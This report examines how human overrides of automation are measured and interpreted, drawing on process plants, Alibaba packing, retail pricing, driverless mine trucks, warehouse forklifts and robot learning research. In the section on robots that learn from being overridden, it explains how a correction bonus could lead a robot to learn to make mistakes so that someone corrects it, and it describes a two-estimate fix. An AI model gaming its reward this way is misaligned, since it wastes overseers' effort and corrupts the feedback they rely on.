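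These figures are more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence of how many loops are in manual today. Honeywell also sold services for finding and repairing bad loops, so it stood to gain from a poor result. Some loops are in manual for good reason, such as a pump being on standby, but standby pumps are unlikely to account for all of the more than 9,000 loops.

As with bypasses, the duration of these takeovers is more informative than their number. An operator who switches a loop to manual in January and leaves it there adds only one override to the year's log, so plants need to measure the share of time each loop spends in automatic.

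### Why operators switch loops off

Operators often switch a control loop to manual because it is poorly tuned. A loop's settings determine how strongly it responds to an error. If a loop that controls the level in a tank responds too strongly, it opens the valve too far, then closes it too far, and the level swings up and down. The operator can stop the swings at once by switching to manual, whereas retuning the loop requires an engineer, who may be busy.

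A sticking valve causes similar swings, but new controller settings won't stop them. Suppose a tank needs its outlet valve to be 51% open, and friction holds the valve still until the loop's command differs from the valve's position by two percentage points, at which point the valve jumps to match the command. With the valve at 50%, the level slowly rises, so the loop raises its command until the valve jumps to 52%. The level then falls, and the loop lowers its command until the valve jumps back to 50%, without ever settling at 51%. In manual mode, the operator can leave the valve alone for an hour and let the level drift, which spares downstream equipment the constant changes in flow.

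When a sensor is faulty, the control loop may work correctly but act on a false reading. If deposits on a thermometer make it read 3°C too low, the loop will heat a reactor to 3°C above its target. An operator who sees from a laboratory sample that the product is too hot is right to take over.

Operators may also lose track of what the automation is doing, particularly with *advanced process control*, software that uses a model of the plant to adjust several control loops together. It may close a valve now because of a change it predicts in half an hour. If the engineer who installed it has left, there may be nobody on the night shift who can explain the move. Some operators then switch the software off, while others leave it on but narrow the range in which it can move each valve.

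The share of time in automatic is also misleading when operators narrow the limits. Suppose a unit runs for 8,400 hours in a year, with its advanced control on for 8,000 of them, or 95%. If operators have fixed six of its ten valves by setting each one's upper and lower limits to the same value, the software can adjust only four of the valves it was meant to control, or 40%. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 38%, a better estimate of how much the plant uses the software.

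An operator who switches a control loop to manual because of a sticking valve or a bad sensor has often noticed the fault before the maintenance staff. But the override also hides the fault, because the loop stops oscillating once it is in manual. Unless someone asks why the loop is in manual, the plant doesn't benefit from what the operator noticed.

In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, a Honeywell article, Ford (2026) argues that plants should give an AI system more authority in steps, as it proves itself under real conditions. Ford reports that in a pilot at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". Extending authority in steps is sensible, but the article does not include figures that would help outsiders judge whether the agent has proved itself, such as how many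 hours it was in control and how often operators took over.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

A warehouse can learn more from an override when its computers record both the program's recommendation and what the worker did instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packing at Cainiao, the logistics division of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm designed to minimize wasted space specified which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun and colleagues found that packers departed from its instructions for more than 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box.

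Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the packer finds a better solution by using information that the algorithm lacks. For example, the algorithm might treat a padded coat as a solid block, while the packer can see that it will squash into a smaller box. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. Eight items may fit into the recommended box in only one arrangement, and a packer with orders waiting may fetch a bigger box instead of searching for that arrangement.

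A bigger box uses more material, and switching to it takes time, presumably because packers often try the smaller one first. Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm rather than recommending stricter supervision. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and the new algorithm adjusted its instructions for these *targeted packages* before anyone started packing.

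Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among targeted packages, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%, according to the published abstract. Another summary of the experiment gives deviation rates of 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.

The predictions were useful but far from certain. Under the old algorithm, workers switched boxes for targeted packages about five times as often as they deviated overall, yet they still left about 70% of the targeted packages in the recommended size or smaller. Some of those packages may now ship in a bigger box than they need, so the time saved has to be weighed against the extra cardboard.

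The two results fit together quite well. If all the time saved came from avoided switches, each avoided switch saved about four-fifths of an average packing time. That is plausible if the packer would otherwise have had to empty the first box and start again. Some of the saving may instead have come from packers who would have kept trying with the smaller box and found the larger one easier.

Alibaba's packers overrode the algorithm less often because it had been changed to suit them. The experiment randomised orders, not packers, so a general change in the packers' attitude would have affected both groups of orders. A manager who saw only the falling override rate might think that the packers had come to trust the algorithm more.

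### Overrides that cost money

Experienced retail staff sometimes make a program's recommendations worse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment with a retailer of car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

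A likely explanation is that the tool had little sales history for a new product, while a merchant might know why customers were starting to ask for it. For an old product, the sales history probably contained most of what the merchant knew. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, describes a similar pattern. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

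Some overrides are hard to find in a log. In the experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers postponed orders that an automatic system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. A company that compared only the quantities ordered would miss many of these decisions.

If bad overrides follow a pattern, a company might be able to block them and keep the useful ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested this with 32,000 products in 12 countries. Software predicted how well staff's proposed price changes would perform, and the company blocked some of those with the worst predictions. Blocking them improved results on average. This suggests that software can identify some bad overrides in advance. However, the experiment covered only overrides that were predicted to do badly, so it does not show that staff should stop changing prices.

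These experiments could measure the value of an override because the companies let some stand and blocked others. A mine cannot ethically test safety this way, because it would have to ignore randomly chosen stop commands and record whether trucks hit people. Evidence from mines therefore comes mainly from interviews and incident reports, which explain how an override can help or harm but rarely show how often it does either.

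### What truck drivers knew

Some of the clearest evidence about what people add to automation comes from a Nevada gold mine that still had drivers, where an automated system told each driver which shovel to go to. For *Analysis of the Interaction between Human Operator and Automated Dispatch*, Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson spent four weeks there in 2011 and collected questionnaires from 86 drivers, who rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7.

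Drivers' answers to the questions about trust averaged a moderately positive 5.05. Among the statements about specific problems, they agreed least with the one that said the system reacted well to sudden changes (3.86). They agreed most strongly that they liked being able to reassign themselves (6.31). Many therefore valued overriding a system they more or less trusted.

The drivers' reasons were often practical. A shovel has to stop for several minutes when it moves along the rock face, but the dispatch system did not account for this, and trucks often queued with their engines running. A driver in the queue could see the problem and ask to go elsewhere. Stahl and colleagues recommended using drivers as sensors. Sixty-eight of the 86 drivers said they would like to enter a shovel's status into the system, and 66 would have liked to report a blocked road.

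In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) studied a Western Australian mine as it changed from manned to driverless haulage. Drivers there had seen the rain, slowed down and warned each other about slippery stretches. The driverless trucks could not detect wet roads, so they relied on traction control and on people to set a lower speed limit for the affected area.

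Even a well-chosen speed limit could create a hazard because of how trucks slowed down to meet it. In the early stages, a truck travelling at 60 km/h would brake immediately when it reached a 20 km/h zone, which could make it leave its lane on a wet road.

### What controllers have to resolve

Much of the work that automation leaves to people goes to controllers, and to technicians and supervisors in the pit. In *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine about these tasks, which included building the virtual model of the mine, clearing objects that trucks had detected and calling trucks into the loading area. Pascoe and colleagues add that people had to reassign trucks when their assignments no longer made sense.

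Most of these tasks are responses to assistance requests, so an override rate would not count them, but people can still make mistakes while doing them. At the crusher, for example, a light shows whether there is room for another load. Drivers sometimes forgot to check it and tipped on red. Driverless trucks also tipped on red, because controllers who tipped a load remotely had to check the same light.

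A controller's instruction can also look correct on screen but be dangerous in the pit. According to WorkSafe Western Australia, the control room operator had directed the truck to turn right and drive round a loop before the 2014 collision with the water cart. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked the intersection on the ground. The cart's driver therefore had to learn about the turn from a screen in his cab, and he did not recognise the truck's path in time.

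### Real and false obstacles

Clearing detected objects is one of the hardest tasks for an outsider to assess, because the truck's stop may or may not have been necessary. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, the trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a lane divider or a vehicle missing from the virtual model, so they reacted to all of these, and a person had to decide whether a stopped truck could proceed.

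A stop for a tumbleweed is a nuisance intervention, but on a wet road it may be more dangerous than driving over the plant. Several trucks braked so suddenly for an object that they slid out of their lanes.

Frequent false detections may also teach people to expect the next one to be false, even though some are real. Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks that, while reversing to tip a load, detected a *windrow*, a bank of earth that stops vehicles from going over an edge. Nobody had surveyed the bank into the virtual model, so a technician looking at the screen might see nothing in the way. Once someone overrode the detection, the truck tried to reverse over the bank to reach its tipping point.

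In such a case, the truck's sensors were right and the map the person relied on was wrong. Although the clearance answered an assistance request, it removed the last protection against a real hazard, as a bypass would. A mine could reduce this risk by requiring a camera view or a report from someone nearby before anyone clears an object that is missing from the map, but trucks would then stop longer for harmless objects such as tumbleweeds.

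Forty-seven of the 432 driverless incidents in the study involved a windrow or rock that a truck had detected. Some of these detections may have been correct, because a rock on the road can be a real obstacle. The count also excludes detections that did not lead to an incident report, so it probably leaves out cases where a truck stopped gently for a tumbleweed and drove on two minutes later.

### The risks of taking over

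Taking a truck out of automatic mode can cause an accident. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes a collision in Western Australia in October 2018. A driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and the system had created a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck.

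After the restart, the truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position. The driver received no warning of this delay and could not see the other truck coming from behind, which had received no signal that the first one had moved. The trucks collided even though every component worked as intended. A short wait for a message confirming that the truck was broadcasting might have prevented the accident.

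In June 2014, a worker calibrating a truck accidentally switched it to manual, and 15 seconds later it drove up a windrow. In February 2018, a worker manually drove a truck a short distance during an inspection and parked it, but it rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that a loss of manual driving skill may have caused the 2018 accident, though the incident summary is too brief to confirm this.

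Returning a machine to automatic operation carries risks too. In Australia's Mining Monthly, a Mining and Energy Union representative described an autonomous vehicle that reversed into an excavator after a communications failure and system reset, while a mineworker was nearby. The union wants clear rules for people who start machines remotely. Such rules would also have helped at the mine where two trucks drove off as operators were about to board them.

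Sometimes no operator takes over when one should. In May 2019, a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one of them, another reversed into a manned excavator that had entered its working area. The bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving towards its programmed position for about 14 seconds, until it lost traction and its control system stopped it. The excavator operator was unhurt.

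The main screen showed the bulldozer with the fault, and the other machines appeared only in small views at the side. Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it understandable that the trainee missed the danger. No collision-avoidance system was working, so neither an operator override nor an envelope intervention prevented the crash.

### What mines count

Mines count incidents more readily than interventions. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of mineworkers. Pascoe and colleagues later published figures for 998 incidents between the 2014 and 2018 financial years.

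| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Most common type of incident | Driver injury (24%) | Truck left its lane (44%) |
| Most common hazard | Driver unaware of situation (25%) | Wet or slippery road (27%) |

The difference in the overall rates is small. If the incidents were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 12. The difference in injuries is far too large to be due to chance, and it is easy to explain because a driverless truck has no one aboard to suffer a back injury on a rough road. The overall rate hides most of this improvement because it combines all the incidents.

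The study is also the source of the claim that the incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90%, but its figures conflict. The yearly rates for all trucks range from 51 to 858 incidents per million hours, yet the study gives the average for the whole period as 921. An average cannot be higher than every yearly rate if both use the same incidents and hours, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or have a different basis. This makes the reported fall weaker evidence than it first appears.

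Other figures still suggest that driverless haulage reduces collisions. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the mining company Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 near misses per million truck-hours at its driverless sites, compared with 2.76 at its manned ones. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. Both comparisons come from the companies, and the sites may differ in other ways. For example, most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, while its manned sites are more spread out.

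How a company files its incidents also matters. Pascoe knew of some truck incidents that did not appear in a search of the mine's health and safety records. Many of those involving driverless trucks were filed under "financial" impacts instead. With nobody in the cab, a truck that slides out of its lane may seem to risk only a repair bill, although it could kill someone in a passing vehicle.

Western Australia's public summaries have a different gap, because a mine has much less reason to report a driverless truck that stopped in good time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that the most common type among the 53 truck incidents was a manned vehicle entering a driverless truck's path and making it brake. There were 18 of these, and in seven the manned vehicle then collided with the truck, but these figures don't show how often braking fails to prevent a collision.

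### How often controllers step in

None of these studies, company figures or incident reports gives the number of human interventions per truck-hour, let alone an independently audited one. The rate can't be estimated from incident reports either. At the mine in the table, the 47 incidents involving detected windrows and rocks amount to roughly one per 10,000 driverless truck-hours. A controller overseeing 25 trucks for a 12-hour shift covers at most 300 truck-hours, and would see one such incident about every 35 shifts. Workers describe clearing objects as a regular part of the job, which they would be unlikely to do if it happened so rarely.

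The true rate matters because small differences in how often each truck needs help add up in the control room. If each truck needs help once every ten hours, a controller with 25 trucks gets a request every 24 minutes. If each needs help every two hours, requests arrive about every five minutes, on top of radio calls and planning.

Accounts of the job suggest a heavy workload. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four Australian companies over six years and worked as a controller for five months. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote her finding that some controllers went up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole shift. Several had expected automation to make their work easier but found it harder. These observations show strain, but not how much of it comes from trucks that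 need help.

The mines probably have much of the information needed to calculate an override rate. According to Chirgwin, all the controllers she interviewed had to write reports on their shifts and justify their actions, even though the fleet software could record much of the data itself. Matching these reports with the software's logs could show how often controllers stepped in and what they knew when they did.

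An operator's knowledge matters more than the number of interventions. The useful overrides in plants, warehouses and mines mostly came from people who could see something missing from the system's data, such as deposits on a thermometer or a shovel that had stopped. The overrides that made things worse often came from people who knew no more than the system, like merchants with a mature product, or who had worse information, like a technician with an outdated map.

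## What makes an override rate rise, and how can the cause be found?

Suppose operators overrode a warehouse's autonomous forklifts 19 times in 1,000 hours last month and 46 times in 1,000 hours this month. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand, and a control chart would flag it. The forklifts may have become worse, but the rate can also rise when they haven't changed or have even improved.

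### Harder work for the same machine

Suppose the forklifts need one override per 100 hours on easy routes and ten on hard ones. Last month they spent 900 hours on easy routes and 100 on hard ones. This month the warehouse gave them more hours on hard routes.

| | Last month | This month | This month, with forklifts 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy routes | 9 in 900 hours | 6 in 600 hours | 4.8 in 600 hours |
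| Hard routes | 10 in 100 hours | 40 in 400 hours | 32 in 400 hours |
| **Overrides per 1,000 hours** | **19** | **46** | **36.8** |

The total more than doubles even though the forklifts haven't changed. If engineers had also improved them by 20% on both kinds of route, the total would still have risen to about 37.

The overall rate $r$ is an average of the rate $r_i$ on each type of route, weighted by the share $w_i$ of hours that the forklifts spend there:

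$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

To remove the effect of the mix, the manager can combine last month's shares with this month's rates. For the improved forklifts, that gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 80, or 15.2 per thousand hours, which is 20% below last month's 19. Statisticians call this *direct standardisation*.

The method needs enough data on each type of route. Ten overrides in 100 hours on hard routes are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 100 hours, so this manager could not confirm a 20% improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the warehouse would need about 3,500 hours on hard routes before the improvement and as many after. A hard route can also change without being relabeled. If someone starts stacking pallets at its corners, its override rate will rise even though the forklifts are the same.

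### Five kinds of cause

| Cause | Typical pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The machine got worse | A jump in updated forklifts on the day of an update, a slow rise in one forklift with a worn sensor, or a slow rise across the fleet as the site drifts away from the training data | Restore the old version, replace the sensor or retrain the software |
| The work got harder | The total rises, but the rate on each type of route stays level | Compare the same mix of work, and decide whether the machine should do the harder jobs |
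| The display or explanations got worse | The rise begins with a new screen, among the supervisors who use it | Repair or restore the screen |
| The people changed | The rise follows new staff, an accident or a new instruction, and appears on many routes at once | Train new staff, or review the instruction |
| The recording changed | Logged overrides rise, but stoppages and output stay the same | Recount both periods under one definition |

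A software update can make a machine better on average but worse at a specific task. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that compares versions of text classifiers. Across three version changes, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, some of them in versions that performed better overall. A forklift update might likewise improve driving in wide aisles but worsen it at blind corners.

Updates can also interact. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examined two updates to a car's cruise control and three to its lane keeping, which together allow 11 new combinations. One full set of tests takes 59 hours of simulation, so testing every combination would take about 27 days. Engineers may therefore have to prioritize tests, and a problem they miss may first appear as extra overrides. They can look for it if the log records the version of every component.

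When a display shows wrong information, the extra overrides may be good decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where staff sometimes saw a wrongly calculated risk score. Their decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one. A manager who responded to the extra overrides by telling staff to follow the screen would have made their decisions worse. The same lesson applies to a control room, although the study looked at office work.

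New staff can change the override rate because they give a machine less time to recover. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by setting the robot a new destination. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, while experienced operators more often waited to see whether the robot would free itself.

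A warehouse that replaces experienced supervisors with new ones will therefore probably see more overrides for problems that the forklifts would have solved. The experiment can't show how many more, because it allowed only one intervention per tunnel. It also had just five experienced operators, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four decisions as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

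People may also override a machine because it is slow. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. When someone took over, the robot's next action was hardly worse than at other times, according to a program trained to do the tasks well, but its progress over the preceding steps had usually stalled or reversed. If this also holds in a warehouse, an update that makes forklifts wait longer at crossings could raise the override rate while making the forklifts safer.

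An override rate can also rise because of a change in how interventions are recorded. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts an intervention whenever a robot exceeds the time limit for its task or an operator aborts the run. Cutting the limit from 60 to 45 seconds would raise that count even if the robot worked as before. Counting the steps under human control instead, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) does, would also change the figure.

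### Checking and splitting the log

The recording is worth checking first, because the check takes little effort and every later step depends on the records. The manager should recount both months from the original events, using one definition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats a run as assisted if a person stepped in at any point, even if the robot finished alone. A site that adopted this rule would record more assisted runs from that day on.

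The manager can then split the overrides by task, site, software version and operator. Splitting them in 20 ways will turn up about one apparently significant difference by chance, so it helps to start with whatever changed just before the rise. If only the night shift's forklifts received the update, and the night shift also has new supervisors, the manager can't separate the two causes from the log alone and would have to swap some forklifts or supervisors between shifts.

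The length of overrides can also help identify the cause. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that most interventions in its field trials required less than 20 seconds of manual driving. If a fleet with a similar history suddenly starts to require ten minutes of manual driving at a time, there is probably a new kind of problem.

### Reading overrides with envelope interventions

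The next comparison is with the safety channel. Both rates should cover the same hours and the same mix of work.

| | Envelope interventions rise | Envelope interventions fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrides rise** | The machine is probably worse or its work harder. Compare routes and software versions. | People may be stepping in before the envelope has to, or making up for an envelope that someone has loosened. Check the safety settings first. |
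| **Overrides fall** | People may be leaving more to the safety channel, or a tighter limit may be adding stops. Check the limits and the supervisors' workload. | The machine may be better or its work easier, or a sensor or log may have failed. Test both with a staged obstacle. |

The top right cell needs the quickest check because one of its two explanations calls for immediate action. If supervisors have only become more cautious, the manager can take time to find out why. If a technician shrank the scanners' protective fields last week, the warehouse should restore them before doing anything else.

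Overrides can also fall because another program is making the corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes software that detects when a learning robot has stopped making progress and steers it back to a more promising position. The software reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. The 57% does not measure how much less correction the robot needed, so a site should log the software's corrections separately, as with automatic resets.

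### Reviewing overrides blind

Reviewers should judge each override without knowing the outcome, because if they know that a forklift would have hit someone, they will tend to see the danger as obvious. They watch the recording up to the moment the supervisor acted and decide whether stopping was reasonable. The recording needs to include the preceding half minute, because the supervisor may have reacted to a lack of progress. A large fleet can review a random sample instead of every override. Mixing recordings from the two months and hiding the dates helps keep reviewers from seeing deterioration just because they expect it.

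Suppose reviewers judge half of last month's 19 overrides reasonable. If they judge 70% of this month's 46 reasonable, reasonable overrides have risen from about 10 to 32, and the machine or its work is the more likely cause. If they judge only 20% reasonable, reasonable overrides have stayed at about 9 while the others have risen from about 10 to 37, so the manager should look at the operators and their screens.

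At least two people should review each case. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), which collects robot failures and human corrections, one person did all the labelling, so nobody could estimate how far a second would have agreed. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each reviewer calls 70% of overrides reasonable, they will agree on 58% by chance. Agreement on 80% then gives a kappa of only about 0.5, which suggests that they need a clearer definition of "reasonable".

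*FailPoint-X* has a good way of handling failures that begin gradually. The labeller marks the earliest moment the failure may have begun and the moment by which it had certainly happened. Reviewers of forklift overrides could do the same, then check whether the supervisor acted before, during or after that interval.

### Replaying what the machine would have done

A review can show that an override was reasonable, but whether it was justified depends on what would have happened otherwise. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo estimated this for takeovers by its test drivers:

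1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover, along with the recorded sensor readings, and simulate its next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else on the road.
3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
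4. They check again for contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people might have moved differently, as with replays of envelope interventions. For example, a driver behind the real car who had no need to brake would probably have braked if that car had slowed as the simulated one does.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. In about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, Waymo counted 29 simulated contacts and 18 real ones. If the percentage covers the same miles, there were more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. That rate is far higher than in Waymo's California reports, mainly because this count includes every exit from automated mode, for any reason.

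Waymo got these results with the software version that was driving when the takeovers happened. The latest version had already benefited from the lessons of those takeovers, so its results could have been misleading.

An engineer looking for the cause of a rise in the override rate can run the old and new software versions on recordings from both last month and this month. If the new version does worse than the old one on both months' recordings, the update is probably to blame. If both versions do worse on this month's recordings, the work has probably become harder. The recordings should include a random sample of ordinary driving as well as overrides. Last month's overrides are all moments when the old version worried someone, so testing on those alone would favour the new one.

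### What replay can't recover

When a supervisor stops a forklift, nobody can observe what it would have done. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is harder if the decision depends on something nobody recorded. For example, if a supervisor stopped the forklift because she heard a shout, her override would look pointless in a replay from the scanner data.

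A simulator that generates what happens next can also omit events that actually happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two *world models*, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see after a given action. When a car had emerged from a side street just after the models' input ended, the models often generated a convincing video of the road without that car.

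Zhang and colleagues scored each video on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 meant it matched a world without the event and 1 meant it matched what would really have happened. They could do this because the cases came from a simulator that can run the same scene twice. The models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38. When the researchers added evidence from the rest of the recording, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. A warehouse that replays an override should likewise use what its cameras recorded afterwards, such as a picker coming round the corner.

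Those later recordings become less useful with every second, because people react to what the forklift actually did. The tests by Zhang and colleagues covered only one second and assumed that nobody else changed course. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts its simulations only shortly before a failure, because an earlier start could change everything that follows. Even in a simulator, two runs may not match exactly. *BranchDrive* (2026) replays one route under several interventions and calls the results "matched" instead of claiming that the starting states are identical. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's replays as "informative, but not definitive", and this applies to the method in general.

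Replay can also show whether the person's correction helped. Jiang and colleagues replayed each tunnel run with and without the human's instruction. Intervention generally helped in three of the four tunnels, but in the other the robot explored more ground alone. Across all four, novices' interventions made no significant difference. In *FailPoint-X*, a practised operator who took over from a robot at the point of failure completed the task in 88.8% of attempts.

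### Changing one thing

If the manager suspects the update after these steps but is still unsure, the best test is to restore the old version on half of the forklifts, chosen at random, and change nothing else. Both groups should have the same routes and supervisors, and the supervisors should not know which version each forklift is running. If the true rates are 20 and 40 overrides per thousand hours, about 1,200 hours in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

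The second group is important because an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one whatever anyone does, and a manager who restored the old version everywhere might wrongly credit it with the improvement. But if replay suggests that the new version could hit someone, the warehouse should immediately withdraw it from every forklift and accept a less certain answer about the cause.

### Robots that learn from being overridden

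In recent robotics research, people's corrections are also used as training data, so overrides change the machine as well as measure its performance. *AutoIntervene* (2026) reports that two rounds of targeted corrections raised the average success rate on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points. In *ARMADA* (2025), the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 points over three rounds of testing, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system, Sirius. ARMADA's rate started higher and had more room to fall, so a company choosing between the two should also compare their final rates.

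Corrections are not always good examples for a robot to learn from. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people performed worse when they took over from a robot than when they demonstrated the full task themselves. People also sometimes corrected a robot towards a different solution that was no better, such as grasping an object from the other side. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), the corrections come from an automated coach and may be unreliable, so the system tries each one in a simulator from the same starting state before learning from it.

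A badly designed learning method can raise the override rate. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for actions that a person took while correcting it, so that it will explore similar actions. Learning programs of this kind usually value an action partly by what follows it, so the mistake just before a correction would also gain value. The robot could then learn to make mistakes so that someone would correct it. With a bonus of 0.5 and a 1% discount per step, an action ten steps before the correction would gain about 0.45.

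Using two separate estimates of value prevents this. One includes the bonus and is used to choose the robot's actions. The other leaves the bonus out and is used to estimate the value of what follows each action. In simulation, this method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single estimate, success fell as the bonus grew.

Their tests on real robots are encouraging but small. A two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. It also poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven of ten attempts, compared with three. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

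### Thresholds for staged autonomy

Ford proposes extending a machine's authority in steps, which the Manufacturing Leadership Council article calls *staged autonomy*. Warehouse operators who want to use override rates for this purpose have to set their own thresholds, and should write them down before seeing the results.

Suppose one supervisor watches four forklifts and the company wants to raise that to eight. It could first require 95% confidence that, on each type of route, the rate of overrides that reviewers judge reasonable is below five per thousand hours. This table gives the operating hours needed to reach that confidence.

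| Reasonable overrides | Hours needed on that type of route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 2,100 |

The company should also set the date of the decision in advance. If it checks the figures every day and promotes the forklifts on the first day they pass, a worse machine will eventually pass by luck. Setting a separate threshold for each type of route prevents the opposite error, in which good forklifts lose their autonomy because harder work has raised their overall override rate.

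Rules for reducing autonomy can require less evidence, because an unnecessary reduction takes up some of supervisors' time, while a delay in making a needed one could lead to an injury. If replay of a single override predicts contact with a person, that could be enough to return that type of route to the previous stage until engineers find the cause. A rise in the total rate should trigger the diagnosis described above but no automatic penalty, which would give supervisors a reason to avoid overriding.

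After each software update, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tests an automatic gate that compares each new version of a robot's skills with the current one and has a 10% threshold for rejecting it. The test used deliberately damaged versions that performed 16.0 to 36.4% worse, so the gate was almost certain to catch them, as the paper acknowledges. According to the paper, the number of good versions rejected by mistake is more informative.

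According to the paper, a success rate of zero before and after an update can also hide damage that a finer measure reveals. An override rate close to zero has the same weakness, so warehouse operators should also compare finer measures, such as how far away each version detects a person.

Engineers can also test software against past failures. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a known failure of driving software into a set of similar scenarios, which engineers can rerun after each update to see whether the original cause persists. For the picker kneeling behind the pallets, the scenarios might vary the forklift's speed, the height of the stack and the picker's position.

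Even if a new version passes, the warehouse should start a new baseline for its override rate. Frequent updates can leave too few hours to do this. If the forklifts spend 400 hours a month on hard routes and receive new software every month, no version will reach the 600 hours that the threshold requires, even with a perfect record. The company would have to update less often, run more forklifts, or decide in advance how closely two versions must agree in replay before hours from one count towards the other.

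## When does a low override rate conceal danger?

An override rate can fall because a machine needs less correction, or because people have stopped correcting it. Suppose a warehouse's forklifts get into ten dangerous situations per thousand hours, and supervisors stop the forklift in nine of them. A year later, supervisors make only three stops per thousand hours. Leaving unnecessary overrides aside, the forklifts may be getting into fewer dangerous situations, or supervisors may be stopping a smaller share of them.

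| Per 1,000 hours | Dangerous situations | Overridden | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Second year, better forklifts | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Second year, less alert supervisors | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The override rate is the same in both versions of the second year, but the less alert supervisors miss about 20 times as many dangerous situations. The override rate is the number of dangerous situations multiplied by the *catch rate*, which is the share of those situations in which a person steps in. The log contains only the product. The difference may not show up in accidents for a long time, because the safety channel will stop many of the forklifts that the supervisors miss.

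### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the catch rate can fall as automation improves. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the rest. In a process plant, the remaining tasks include watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Operators get worse at both when they no longer run the plant themselves.

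An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched the controls for years may handle them like a beginner. That operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong by the time they take over.

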